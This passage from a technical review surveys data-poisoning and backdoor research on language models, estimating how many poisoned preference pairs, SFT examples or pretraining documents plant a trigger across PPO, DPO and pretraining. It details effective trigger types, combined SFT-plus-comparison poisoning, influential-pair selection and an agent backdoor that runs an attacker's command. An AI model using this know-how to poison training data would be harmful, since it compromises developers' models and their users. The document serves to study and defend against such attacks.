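The frequency of angry, violent requests in the honest data therefore matters, but Dutta and colleagues don't report it. Harmless-base consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, so hostile wording is probably not unusual. If 1% of the honest prompts had the feature, honest and poisoned pairs would be about equal in number, and the toy model would put the triggered margin near zero. The attack was as successful as with "SUDO", so some part of this reasoning is wrong. Honest prompts with the feature may make up much less than 1% of the data, or the models may distinguish an outburst added to the end of a prompt from anger throughout it. The rule may also work differently for DPO.

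Even models poisoned with "SUDO" answered 20% to 48% of violent prompts harmfully when the prompts contained an unfamiliar angry sentence instead of "SUDO". Poisoning with 100 angry sentences raised these rates by 22 to 24 points in all three models. This increase estimates the backdoor's effect better than the raw percentages do.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, which does use a reward model. At 1% poison, "SUDO" gave success rates of 62.5% for Gemma-2B and 62.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, and the angry sentences gave 60.0% and 63.2%. These figures measure the policy's behavior, not how accurately the reward model ranked pairs with angry triggers.

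### A long random string that was hard to learn

Boisvert and colleagues found that a trigger's rarity isn't all that matters when backdooring web-browsing agents. A trigger made of readable accessibility text, the hidden descriptions that web pages provide for screen readers, worked better than a string of made-up request and session identifiers, even though a random string never occurs by chance. The training set had about 45,000 examples.

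| Trigger | Length | Success at 5% poison | Success at 25% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Readable text | 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
| Random identifiers | 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random identifiers | 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

The readable trigger reached a 99% success rate with 454 poisoned examples. The random trigger fell well short of that with about 11,000, so it would have needed more than 25 times as many. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so a model needs more examples to associate them with a behaviour.

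The rule about trigger-bearing pairs does not predict this gap because it describes only how the required number grows with the dataset. The starting number depends on how much each poisoned pair moves the model. In the toy model, this is the step size s, which does not depend on the trigger's frequency. A trigger that the model barely represents as a distinct feature would have a small s and need many examples, however rare it was.

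A second explanation would bring the result closer to the rule. Web pages contain many identifiers and session codes, so a model may treat the trigger as just another one. Although the exact string is unique, the feature the model detects could be common, and clean pages would then train the model to ignore such strings. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

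It is also surprising that Rando and Tramèr found meaningless strings worked no worse as triggers. Their triggers were much shorter than the agents' and always came at the end of the prompt, where a reward model can easily detect them. The agents had to find their triggers in the middle of a long page and then produce a specific action. Reward models may therefore learn long random triggers less easily than short ones, but nobody has tested long triggers on a reward model.

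### What a test of rarity would vary

Each of these comparisons changes the wording, length or meaning of the trigger along with its frequency. A cleaner test would keep the trigger the same and vary how often it appears in honest prompts. An experimenter could add "SUDO" to 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the honest prompts in harmless-base, leave their labels unchanged, and train reward models with several poison counts at each frequency.

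In the toy model, bringing the triggered margin to zero would take 160, 190, 480 and about 4,250 poisoned pairs. Only the pattern is a prediction. The number needed should barely change up to 0.1% and then rise steeply. If the measured number had still not risen at 10%, the rule would be wrong for reward models.

Two more experiments would separate the effect of the trigger's frequency from the other factors. Repeating the 0.1% condition with a dataset ten times larger would show whether the number of honest pairs containing the trigger matters or only their share. Under the rule, the number of poisoned comparisons required would rise from 190 to 480. Comparing a natural sentence with a random string of equal length, both absent from the honest data, would measure how much the trigger's form matters.

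Training a reward model for every combination of four frequencies, five poison counts and three random seeds takes 60 runs, which is a manageable amount of compute. Wang and colleagues needed about eight hours on eight A100 graphics processors to train a 7B reward model and then a policy with PPO, on a dataset nearly eight times as large as harmless-base. Training only the 60 reward models would take a small fraction of 60 times that compute.

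## Constant-count results in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size separately, in both pretraining and SFT. No one has yet run this experiment on preference data. In both settings, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor hardly changed as the clean data grew twentyfold or more. Much of the worry that a few hundred comparisons could compromise a dataset of millions comes from this result, but how far it applies to reward models depends on the details.

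### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

Souly and colleagues pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as much data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, using three random seeds for each count, for 72 models in total.

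The backdoor made models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise above 50 per token meant the text had visibly degraded. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

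| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | failed | worked | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | failed | worked | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140 billion | failed | worked | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | failed | worked | 0.00016% |

*Shares assume the average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.*

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped for every model and dataset size throughout training.

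Only three counts were tried, so the table doesn't rule out some growth in the number of documents needed. The 600M model needed more than 100 documents and the 13B model needed at most 250, so the requirement grew less than 2.5-fold while the data grew about 22-fold. The exponent α is therefore below about 0.3, a bound close to the top of the rough range from the two preference datasets in *Best-of-Venom*. Under the fraction hypothesis, the 13B model would have needed more than 2,100 documents. The overlapping curves during training suggest that the real growth is well below 2.5-fold.

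Model size and dataset size rose together in this design. Larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, as Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning, which would hide some dilution by the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range and only for the two smallest models. A company that collects ten times as many comparisons without enlarging its reward model would get the full benefit of any such dilution.

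### Changing the mixture

To run experiments with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They tried to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Over 300 training steps, they tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success rates were similar among runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, although the runs with lower poisoning rates had trained on far more clean data by then.

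They also poisoned the model at three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, holding the learning rate fixed. About four fully poisoned batches were enough each time, so four times as much earlier clean training did not visibly protect the model.

The arrangement of the poison within batches did matter, because the model needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They propose that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and that crowding the poison into fewer batches reduces the number of steps. This should rarely matter for preference data. With 212 poisoned pairs in 42,500 and batches of 64, there is about one poisoned pair for every three batches, so most poisoned pairs are the only one in their batch.

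### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In the SFT experiments, Souly and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, and trained it to comply when a request ended with the trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, trained for one epoch, and reported the median of five runs per setting. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

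They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and found the same pattern, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not say why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the service's training method.

The clearest figures come from a second GPT-3.5 experiment, which planted the switch to German using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions with answers. At all three sizes, attack success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Even if the smallest dataset needed 50 examples and the largest 90, α would be only 0.13.

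The evidence is thinner at the largest size, where cost limited most poison counts to one run and the borderline counts of 40, 50 and 60 to two runs each.

### Learning rate and order

Learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 total examples, lowering GPT-3.5's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama showed the same trend. The toy model predicts the direction of this effect but overstates its size. Its count is inversely proportional to the step size, so it predicts a 16-fold increase instead of the observed 4.5-fold increase.

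Even if dataset size doesn't matter, the number of poisoned examples needed in one study is a poor guide to the number needed for another developer's model. Changing one training setting affected the number needed more than changing the dataset size by a factor of 100 did. Reward models often train at low learning rates, which would increase the number of poisoned comparisons needed.

The results above come from mixing poison randomly into the training data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of Llama's training, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not. The model needed more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, so clean data did offer protection in this arrangement. They have no good explanation for this. Late poison was ineffective when the learning rate shrank during training, because the last steps barely change the model.

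They report in the text of an appendix that 20 examples were enough when the poison came at the start, but in a figure caption that early poison was mostly ineffective. A longer run helps reconcile the two accounts, because continued training on about 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated the backdoor. Someone who contributes a few preference pairs normally can't control their order, but this forgetting matters in a shuffled dataset too. The effect of poisoned pairs that come early has to last through all the clean training that follows, and a larger dataset contains more of it.

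### The log log n formula

To describe how slowly the requirement grows, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits the data. For the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5 it gave

attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the dataset size and k is the poison count. As k rises, the exponent 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Solving for k at a fixed success rate gives a requirement that grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count for 80% success by about 17%, and going on to 10 million raises it by another 9%.

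The formula describes the trend better than the counts themselves. With its stated base of 0.9, it gives counts of 32 and 37 for 80% success, well below the measured 50 to 90. The base was probably rounded, because a base of 0.95 would give 65 and 76. The percentage growth is the same with either base.

They caution that many different functions fit the same points, that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, and that the outcome depends on which mathematical operations the search may use. The equation they fitted to the Pythia experiments does not depend on dataset size. A slowly growing power law such as n^0.03 would match the GPT-3.5 trend about as well as the double logarithm.

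A bigger problem for extrapolation is that a smooth formula can't predict a change of regime. In the toy model, if a trigger occurs in 0.01% of honest prompts, a fit to datasets of up to 425,000 pairs would be flat, even though the number of poisoned pairs required starts to climb just beyond that size.

### A precedent in image-text learning

Measurements from 2021 show what the end of a flat stretch may look like. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* studied models that learn from captioned images by matching each image to its own caption rather than to the others. To compare dataset sizes, it measured how much the model's similarity score for two images rose when both carried the trigger, a small patch, and averaged the increase over eight models per setting.

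With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million examples. With 75, it stayed strong in datasets of up to 1 million examples but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The study's interpretation is that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the poison appears often enough.

The two lines are also compatible with the backdoor needing a minimum fraction of poisoned images. The 75 images are about one in 13,000 in a dataset of 1 million and one in 27,000 in a dataset of 2 million. The 300 images were never that sparse, because they were still one in 10,000 at 3 million, the largest size in the experiment. If the backdoor fades once poisoned images are rarer than about one in 20,000, the line for 300 images would start to fall at around 6 million. A fixed count would then work only up to some dataset size, and that size would grow with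 the count.

A different attack in the same study, which aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger, supports the same conclusion. Three poisoned examples among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, although the two datasets also differ in content.

Larger models acquired the backdoor more reliably. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired it, one with 5 million did in some runs, and one with 30 million did in every run. All three are far smaller than today's reward models.

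### Poisoning without a trigger

More clean data dilutes the poison in attacks that have no trigger and aim only to make a model worse. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) studies such attacks on image classifiers and sets the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training set. It found that existing attacks that use only the training data, such as flipping labels, are weak and often fail against deep networks.

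In the toy model, an attack without a trigger is the case f = 1, in which every honest pair contradicts the poison. Reducing the margin on ordinary prompts to zero in this case takes 0.46 × N consistently wrong labels, or about 19,600 pairs for a dataset of 42,500 and 196,000 for one of 425,000. Causing a smaller loss of accuracy takes fewer, but the number still rises in proportion to N. Collecting more clean comparisons therefore protects a developer against careless or hostile labelling that isn't tied to a trigger.

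### Harder behaviours in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that is harder to learn than writing gibberish: an agent that would run the attacker's command on the user's computer when it met the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then gave each model clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning before the final test. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, which is a generous measure.

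| Model | Corpus (tokens) | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0% | no run | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | no run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

*Attack success after all training stages, with a rare string as the trigger.*

They also tested 250 poisoned documents with a second trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, in all three models. The success rate was also 0%, so 250 documents failed in all five runs. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the attack on the 4B model succeeded on average 10.5% of the time with the rare string and 92.7% with the file path.

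The low-dose runs used one seed each, and the 4B model did worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attributed to noise. Because of this noise, the table can't show whether the count or the fraction matters, but it does show that 250 documents isn't a general threshold. Souly and colleagues had suggested that more complex behaviours might need more data, and the number of documents needed can stay constant as N grows while differing by orders of magnitude between behaviours.

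Much of the gap may come from the clean training that follows the poison. In a separate test by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning on English answers to German questions nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor in Pythia. A reward model usually gets no such clean training, because the comparisons are the last data it trains on. Reversing a ranking is also probably simpler than producing a particular command. In both respects, backdooring a reward model resembles the gibberish experiment more than the agent experiment.

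### The same count with different examples

In *Pick Your Poison*, success rates ranged from 3% to 80% between poison sets of the same size, but these sets were very small. The smaller runs had 2 to 5 poisoned examples among 100 to 200 clean ones, and the larger runs had 5 to 9 among 900 to 1,000. In one setting, 82% of randomly drawn sets had no success. The average success rate was 4%, and the strongest of 1,500 random sets reached 39%.

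A poison budget based on random draws is therefore closer to a typical case than to a worst case. The spread between draws should shrink as the sets grow, because differences between individual examples average out better over 200 comparisons than over four. But the study did not test RLHF poisoning, and no published experiment measures this spread for reward models.

The same study doubled the clean data while keeping the poisoned examples fixed. Attack success fell to 0% when every training step used the whole dataset, but reached as high as 71% on individual seeds when each step used a small batch. A plausible reason is that in a whole-dataset step, each poisoned example has a weight of 1/N, where N is the dataset size, so doubling the clean data roughly halves it. In a small batch, a poisoned example has a large share of the step it appears in, however many other steps there are. Developers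 train reward models in small batches, so this result mildly supports the count hypothesis, although the wide variation between seeds weakens the evidence.

### Does the result transfer to reward models?

The main reason to expect constant-count results to transfer to reward models is the gradient argument that honest pairs without the trigger barely change the model's response to it. This argument requires the trigger to be absent from clean data, as it was in the pretraining and SFT experiments and as is true of Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" trigger. Reward models are also typically pretrained language models with a new output layer, so the same kind of network learns the trigger. The only direct support from preference data is the two-dataset comparison in *Best-of-Venom*, which planted a favoured name instead of a prompt trigger.

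One objection is that a poisoned comparison provides less training signal than a poisoned pretraining document. The document contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own prediction error. The comparison gives one error for the whole pair, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1 in magnitude. However, the reward model only has to rank two existing responses, which is easier than writing in another language. These differences affect how many poisoned pairs a backdoor takes, but they are no reason to expect that number to grow with the dataset.

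The image-text experiments also trained models to score the right match above the alternatives, much as a reward model learns to score one response above another. In those experiments, 300 poisoned images were enough across a sixtyfold range of dataset sizes, so a comparison objective does not by itself imply the fraction hypothesis.

Those models also trained for 30 epochs, which partly addresses the concern about repeated passes. The SFT experiments used a single epoch, and some public reward-model code uses two. As in the toy model, extra passes change how many poisoned examples are needed but not how that number grows with dataset size, as long as small and large datasets get the same number of passes.

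Label noise is a more serious difference between these experiments and reward-model training. Souly and colleagues checked the language of every question and answer before the language-switching runs, so their clean data contained no language errors. In preference data, roughly a quarter of the labels go against the reward model's own judgement. In the toy model, an attacker whose poisoned labels are equally noisy needs a little under twice as many pairs, whatever the size of the dataset. Noise also changes the effect of the honest data. GPT-3.5 already answers English questions in English, so the clean examples gave it little to correct. A reward model that agrees with its labels 73% of the time has an average loss of about 0.58, even when it predicts those odds perfectly, so honest pairs keep changing its weights until the end of training. No experiment has measured how much of a backdoor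 those changes erase.

The most serious objection to applying these results to reward models comes from the design of the harmful-request experiments. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. A run with 50 poisoned examples therefore had 50 refusals, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The rest was harmless instruction data, which has little to do with the decision to refuse.

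Preference data is different. In harmless-base, nearly every honest pair bears on the judgement the attacker wants to reverse, and the number of such pairs grows with N. Rando and Tramèr's smallest dose was 212 poisoned pairs to about 42,300 honest ones, a ratio of 1 to 200. In a dataset ten times as large, the same 212 pairs would make the ratio 1 to 2,000. With enough honest pairs, a model that applies the same weights to prompts with and without the trigger could carry the normal judgement over to triggered prompts.

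Two other results make this less worrying. The language-switching data had no such matching, since every clean example paired an English question with an English answer. The number of poisoned examples required stayed between 50 and 90 as the clean examples grew a hundredfold, though these were easy examples that barely train the model. In Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, 90 poisoned examples installed a backdoor despite 4,410 correct refusals, a ratio of 49 to 1. Together with Rando and Tramèr's 200 to 1, this shows that a backdoor can survive when relevant clean examples heavily outnumber the poisoned ones.

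None of these experiments increased the number of relevant, imperfectly labelled examples while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. For a rare trigger, the number of poisoned pairs needed will probably stay nearly constant between 42,500 and 425,000 total pairs, where the fine-tuning evidence is closest in scale. This is much less likely at several million pairs, where the image-text backdoor with 75 poisoned examples had already begun to weaken.

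## How many poisoned comparisons the trained policy needs

Users of a chat assistant interact with its policy, not its reward model, and the policy can go on refusing harmful requests even after a few hundred poisoned comparisons have reversed the reward model's rankings. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, backdooring the policy took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons as backdooring the reward model. For DPO, published figures for the poison needed range from 0.5% to more than 10% of the data.

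### Why a reversed reward model may not be enough

PPO trains the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, SFT model)

where x is a prompt and y is a response that the policy writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of the SFT model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Rando and Tramèr add a term that keeps training the model on ordinary text, so that it retains its other skills.

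The attacker's labels affect only the reward model r. During PPO the policy writes the responses, so the reversed reward model can reward a harmful response to a triggered prompt only if the policy writes one. Suppose the SFT model complies with one harmful request in 100 and PPO samples one response per prompt. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, PPO includes 212 triggered prompts and the policy complies about twice. At 5% it complies about 21 times. An SFT model that complies with one request in 10,000 would probably never comply at either poisoning rate.

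The trigger also has to appear in the PPO prompts. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO, and call this assumption crucial. If the developer wrote new prompts for PPO, the reward model would still be reversed, but the policy would never be trained on prompts containing the trigger.

The KL penalty limits the effect even when harmful responses do turn up. At the optimum of the objective, each response has its probability under the SFT model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the reversed reward model scores complying with a triggered request g points above refusing it. Then

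odds of complying after PPO = odds before PPO × e^(g/β)

| Compliance before PPO | After PPO, g = 0.1 | After PPO, g = 1 | After PPO, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 22% | 89% |
| 50% | 58% | 97% | 99.9% |

*Calculated with β = 0.3. The figures only illustrate the formula, because reward scales and implementations of the penalty differ.*

A reward model with g = 0.1 has the same triggered accuracy as one with g = 2, but only the second moves the policy far. This is one reason adding poison can still matter after the reward model's accuracy has stopped falling. The starting rate of compliance matters just as much, and an attacker can raise it by poisoning the SFT data.

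### The backdoor appeared at 5%

Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies against poisoned 7B reward models for one epoch with PPO. They tested each policy on 224 prompts, with and without "SUDO" at the end. A clean reward model then scored the responses, with the trigger removed from the prompt so that only the response could affect the score. A lower score on triggered prompts means more harmful responses.

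At a poison fraction of 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, the trigger made both policies more harmful, and the effect was stronger at 10%. In the printed sample responses, the policies trained at 4% did not comply with triggered requests. Scores on ordinary prompts held steady throughout.

The reward model's triggered accuracy barely changed between those two doses, from 30.4% at 4% to 28.2% at 5%, so accuracy alone would not have predicted where the policy's backdoor began. The larger dose also adds about 425 triggered prompts to PPO and makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings. With one run per setting, chance could also have shifted the threshold by about a percentage point.

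They conclude that model size does not affect robustness. However, they varied only the policy's size, and the two policies differ by less than a factor of two. Every reward model had 7 billion parameters.

With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, or about 1,280 pairs, the standard attack failed. It still failed when training also included helpfulness comparisons, but it succeeded with two epochs of PPO or when only conversations about murder were poisoned. The single-topic backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but generalised poorly to other harmful topics. The reward model, by contrast, learned from murder conversations alone to reverse its rankings on every topic. In PPO, the triggered prompts were all about murder, so the policy was not trained to comply with triggered requests about anything else.

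A narrow backdoor may therefore need fewer comparisons because they all train the policy on similar prompts. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only prompts with violent intent and tested on violent prompts. They got success rates above 60% after PPO with 1% of the data poisoned, about 425 pairs. The 5% figure is for a backdoor that works on any harmful request, so it should not reassure a developer worried about a single topic.

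### Does the second epoch show that the fraction matters?

The two-epoch policy saw more triggered prompts than the policy trained at 5%, yet its backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training. The comparison involves these quantities:

| Run | Distinct triggered prompts | Triggered prompts seen | Ordinary prompts seen | Reward model's triggered accuracy | Backdoor in the policy |
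|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, one epoch | 1,280 | 1,280 | 41,200 | 38.2% | no |
| 3%, two epochs | 1,280 | 2,550 | 82,500 | 38.2% | yes, weaker |
| 5%, one epoch | 2,130 | 2,130 | 40,400 | 28.2% | yes |

*Prompt counts calculated from the dataset size. Accuracies are those of the 7B reward models with randomly chosen poison.*

The second epoch repeats all the prompts, both clean and triggered. The policy therefore trains on each triggered prompt twice, but the number of distinct poisoned examples, k, stays at 1,280. The dataset size, N, is the same in all three runs, so they cannot show whether the result depends on the fraction of poisoned examples or on their number.

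The random 7B run at 3% was unusually weak, so the two-epoch policy also learned from a reward model that had reversed its rankings less completely than the one at 5%. A second epoch of PPO doesn't improve the reward model. The weaker backdoor could come from the weaker reward model, from having fewer distinct prompts, or from the lower poison fraction.

The first two rows also count against a strict version of the inference. Both runs have a poison fraction of 3%, but only the longer one produced a backdoor, so the fraction cannot be all that matters.

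### Poisoning the comparisons alone

Rando and Tramèr poisoned both their SFT data and their comparisons. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues separated the two kinds of poisoning. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and took their comparisons from harmless-base. The trigger was an ordinary sentence. They read the responses to 250 held-out harmful requests and counted those that complied.

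Attack success after PPO was near zero when the SFT data was clean and 5% of the comparisons were poisoned (about 2,130 pairs if the whole dataset was used). It was also near zero when the SFT data was poisoned and the comparisons were clean, although the SFT model had complied with more than 90% of triggered requests before PPO. Success rose sharply only when both the SFT data and the comparisons were poisoned with the same trigger.

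For Llama-3 8B, replacing about 22 of the 4,500 refusal examples (0.5%) in the SFT stage was enough to separate the scores of triggered and ordinary responses when 5% of the comparisons were also poisoned. The SFT poison raises the starting rate of compliance in the formula, and the poisoned reward model then rewards behaviour that a clean one would suppress.

Qwen3 1.7B resisted the backdoor even with 2% of its refusal examples and 10% of the comparisons poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as a capacity threshold, below which a model does not carry the backdoor through PPO. Their caption for the grid behind the near-zero result is probably wrong. It names Qwen3 1.7B, but the grid shows successful combined attacks, which they say never occurred in that model. Separate reward scores for Llama-3 8B show the same pattern, so the conclusion does not depend on the grid.

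### Two answers at the same dose

Rando and Tramèr say their attack also works with clean SFT data, but it is unclear whether they mean that it reverses the reward model or backdoors the policy. Sanderson and colleagues measured the policy directly, so their result deserves more weight.

Both could still be right. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data contained 4,500 refusals, which probably left a model that almost never complied. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's comparisons, which were only the less harmful of each pair. Their unpoisoned policies became considerably more harmless during PPO, so the SFT model must have had room to improve. If a model sometimes complies, a reversed reward model can reinforce that compliance. The triggers, base models and PPO settings also differ, and Sanderson and colleagues trained only a set of added weights during PPO,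 not the whole policy.

Which result applies depends on how the developer builds the SFT data. Rando and Tramèr took theirs from the preferred responses in the comparisons, so an annotator who flipped a label also put a harmful response in the SFT data. At a 5% poison fraction, that came to about 2,130 poisoned SFT examples, compared with the 22 that mattered for Llama-3. Their budget applies to a developer who reuses preferred responses in this way. With separate, clean SFT data, Sanderson and colleagues found no working backdoor at any poison fraction up to 5%, so the budget in their setting is above 2,130 pairs.

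### DPO needs less poison in some studies

DPO replaces the reward model with a quantity computed from the policy itself:

implicit reward of a response = β × log(policy's probability / SFT model's probability)

DPO minimises the same pairwise loss that a reward model uses. The poisoned pair already contains the harmful response, so training can favour that response whether or not the policy would have written it. It also needs no separate set of prompts.

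Sanderson and colleagues used DPO on clean SFT models and got 92.8% attack success with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned (about 640 pairs of the full dataset) and 100% with 2% (about 850). The model was Qwen3 1.7B, the one that resisted poisoned PPO at 10%. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of training method changes how many poisoned pairs are needed, although they trained all of the model's weights with DPO and only a set of added weights with PPO.

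Poisoning the SFT data as well reduced the number of poisoned comparisons the attack needed. With 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the comparison pairs poisoned, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a total budget of 1.5%, split between two stages. But the two percentages have different denominators, so budgets that span several stages should be given as counts. The split attack used about 450 poisoned examples, compared with 640 for the attack on comparisons alone.

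In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report a much lower figure. They say poisoning 0.5% of 42,537 pairs, about 212, is enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO. This figure assumes the attacker has a copy of the model already trained on the clean data and uses it to select the most influential pairs. They also tested randomly chosen pairs, which are closer to what an ordinary annotator could supply.

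| Model and choice of pairs | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, random | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 7B, selected | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B, random | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B, selected | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 | 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B, random | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 |
| Gemma 7B, selected | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.23 |

*Gap between a clean reward model's scores for ordinary and triggered responses, after five epochs of DPO. A larger gap means a stronger backdoor.*

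Random poisoning at 0.5% had no effect on any of the three models, even after five passes through the data. At 4% it worked in all three. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO and PPO are about equally robust to random poisoning, with budgets of 4% to 5%. They also compared the two methods directly at 10% and found similar results, but a dose that high would hide any difference in the minimum each one needs.

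Their headline figure also makes the attack look a little easier than it is. By this measure, poisoning 212 selected pairs had 47% to 81% of the effect of poisoning a random 4% of the data. The selected attack came close to or exceeded the random one in all three models only at 1%, or about 425 pairs. The most influential pairs also varied between models. Llama 2 shared almost none of them with the other two, so an attacker who selected pairs with the wrong model would lose much of the advantage. An attack without a trigger required poisoning 25% of the data, even with selected pairs.

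### An exponential curve and mixed results on size

The *POISONBENCH* team used DPO on 22 models with clean SFT data. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons so that a trigger made the policy mention a chosen name. They then varied the poison fraction from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two names and fitted

log f = a × r + b

where f is the frequency of the name and r the poison fraction. Four of the six fits were very close. The team concludes that even minimal poisoning can substantially change a model's behaviour.

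The equation, however, predicts that small doses multiply the frequency but leave it tiny, and that the effect becomes large only at a poison fraction of several per cent. For Llama-3 8B and the carmaker Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41. The predicted frequency is 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a poison fraction of 0.5%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 78% at 5%. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, because a frequency cannot exceed 100%. The fit for Llama-3 8B and the name Trump passes that limit before the poison fraction reaches 3%.

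This shape is the reverse of the reward-model curve, in which the first 212 pairs produced most of the effect. A name the policy would hardly ever mention unprompted has to become far more probable before it appears at all, whereas the reward model's ranking flips once the margin crosses zero.

Model size had no consistent effect in the name attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in the name's frequency was 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.

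A second attack, on a dataset called UltraFeedback, swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs so that a trigger would lower the quality of responses. This attack is closer to reversing a reward model, and its results were more consistent. In all six families with more than one size, the larger models lost more quality. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average drop grew with each increase in model size, from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion. Some of this trend may come from how the loss is measured, since a model that starts with better responses has more quality to lose.

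Changing the training method mattered less than changing the model. With a Llama-2 7B model, the average drop was 30 points for DPO and between 23 and 29 points for four related methods. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant meant to reduce overfitting, had the smallest drop.

### How the measure changes the budget

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), whether 10% poison was enough depended on the measure of success. After DPO, a Pythia model preferred the planted response in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. By that measure, 10% poison was more than enough, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. The trigger was a topic, and the same kind of trigger reached at least 99% success in supervised sentiment classification with 100 poisoned examples,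 so the topic was not hard to recognise.

An average gap of 2.5 points between ordinary and triggered responses could mean that every response became somewhat worse or that half of them became much worse, and only the second would show up as a high attack success rate. Pathmanathan and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). For Llama 2 after five epochs, the run with 0.5% selected poison scored 3.42 and the run with 4% random poison scored 3.43, which supports their claim of equal effect. But the clean reward model gave the same two runs 2.46 and 3.02.

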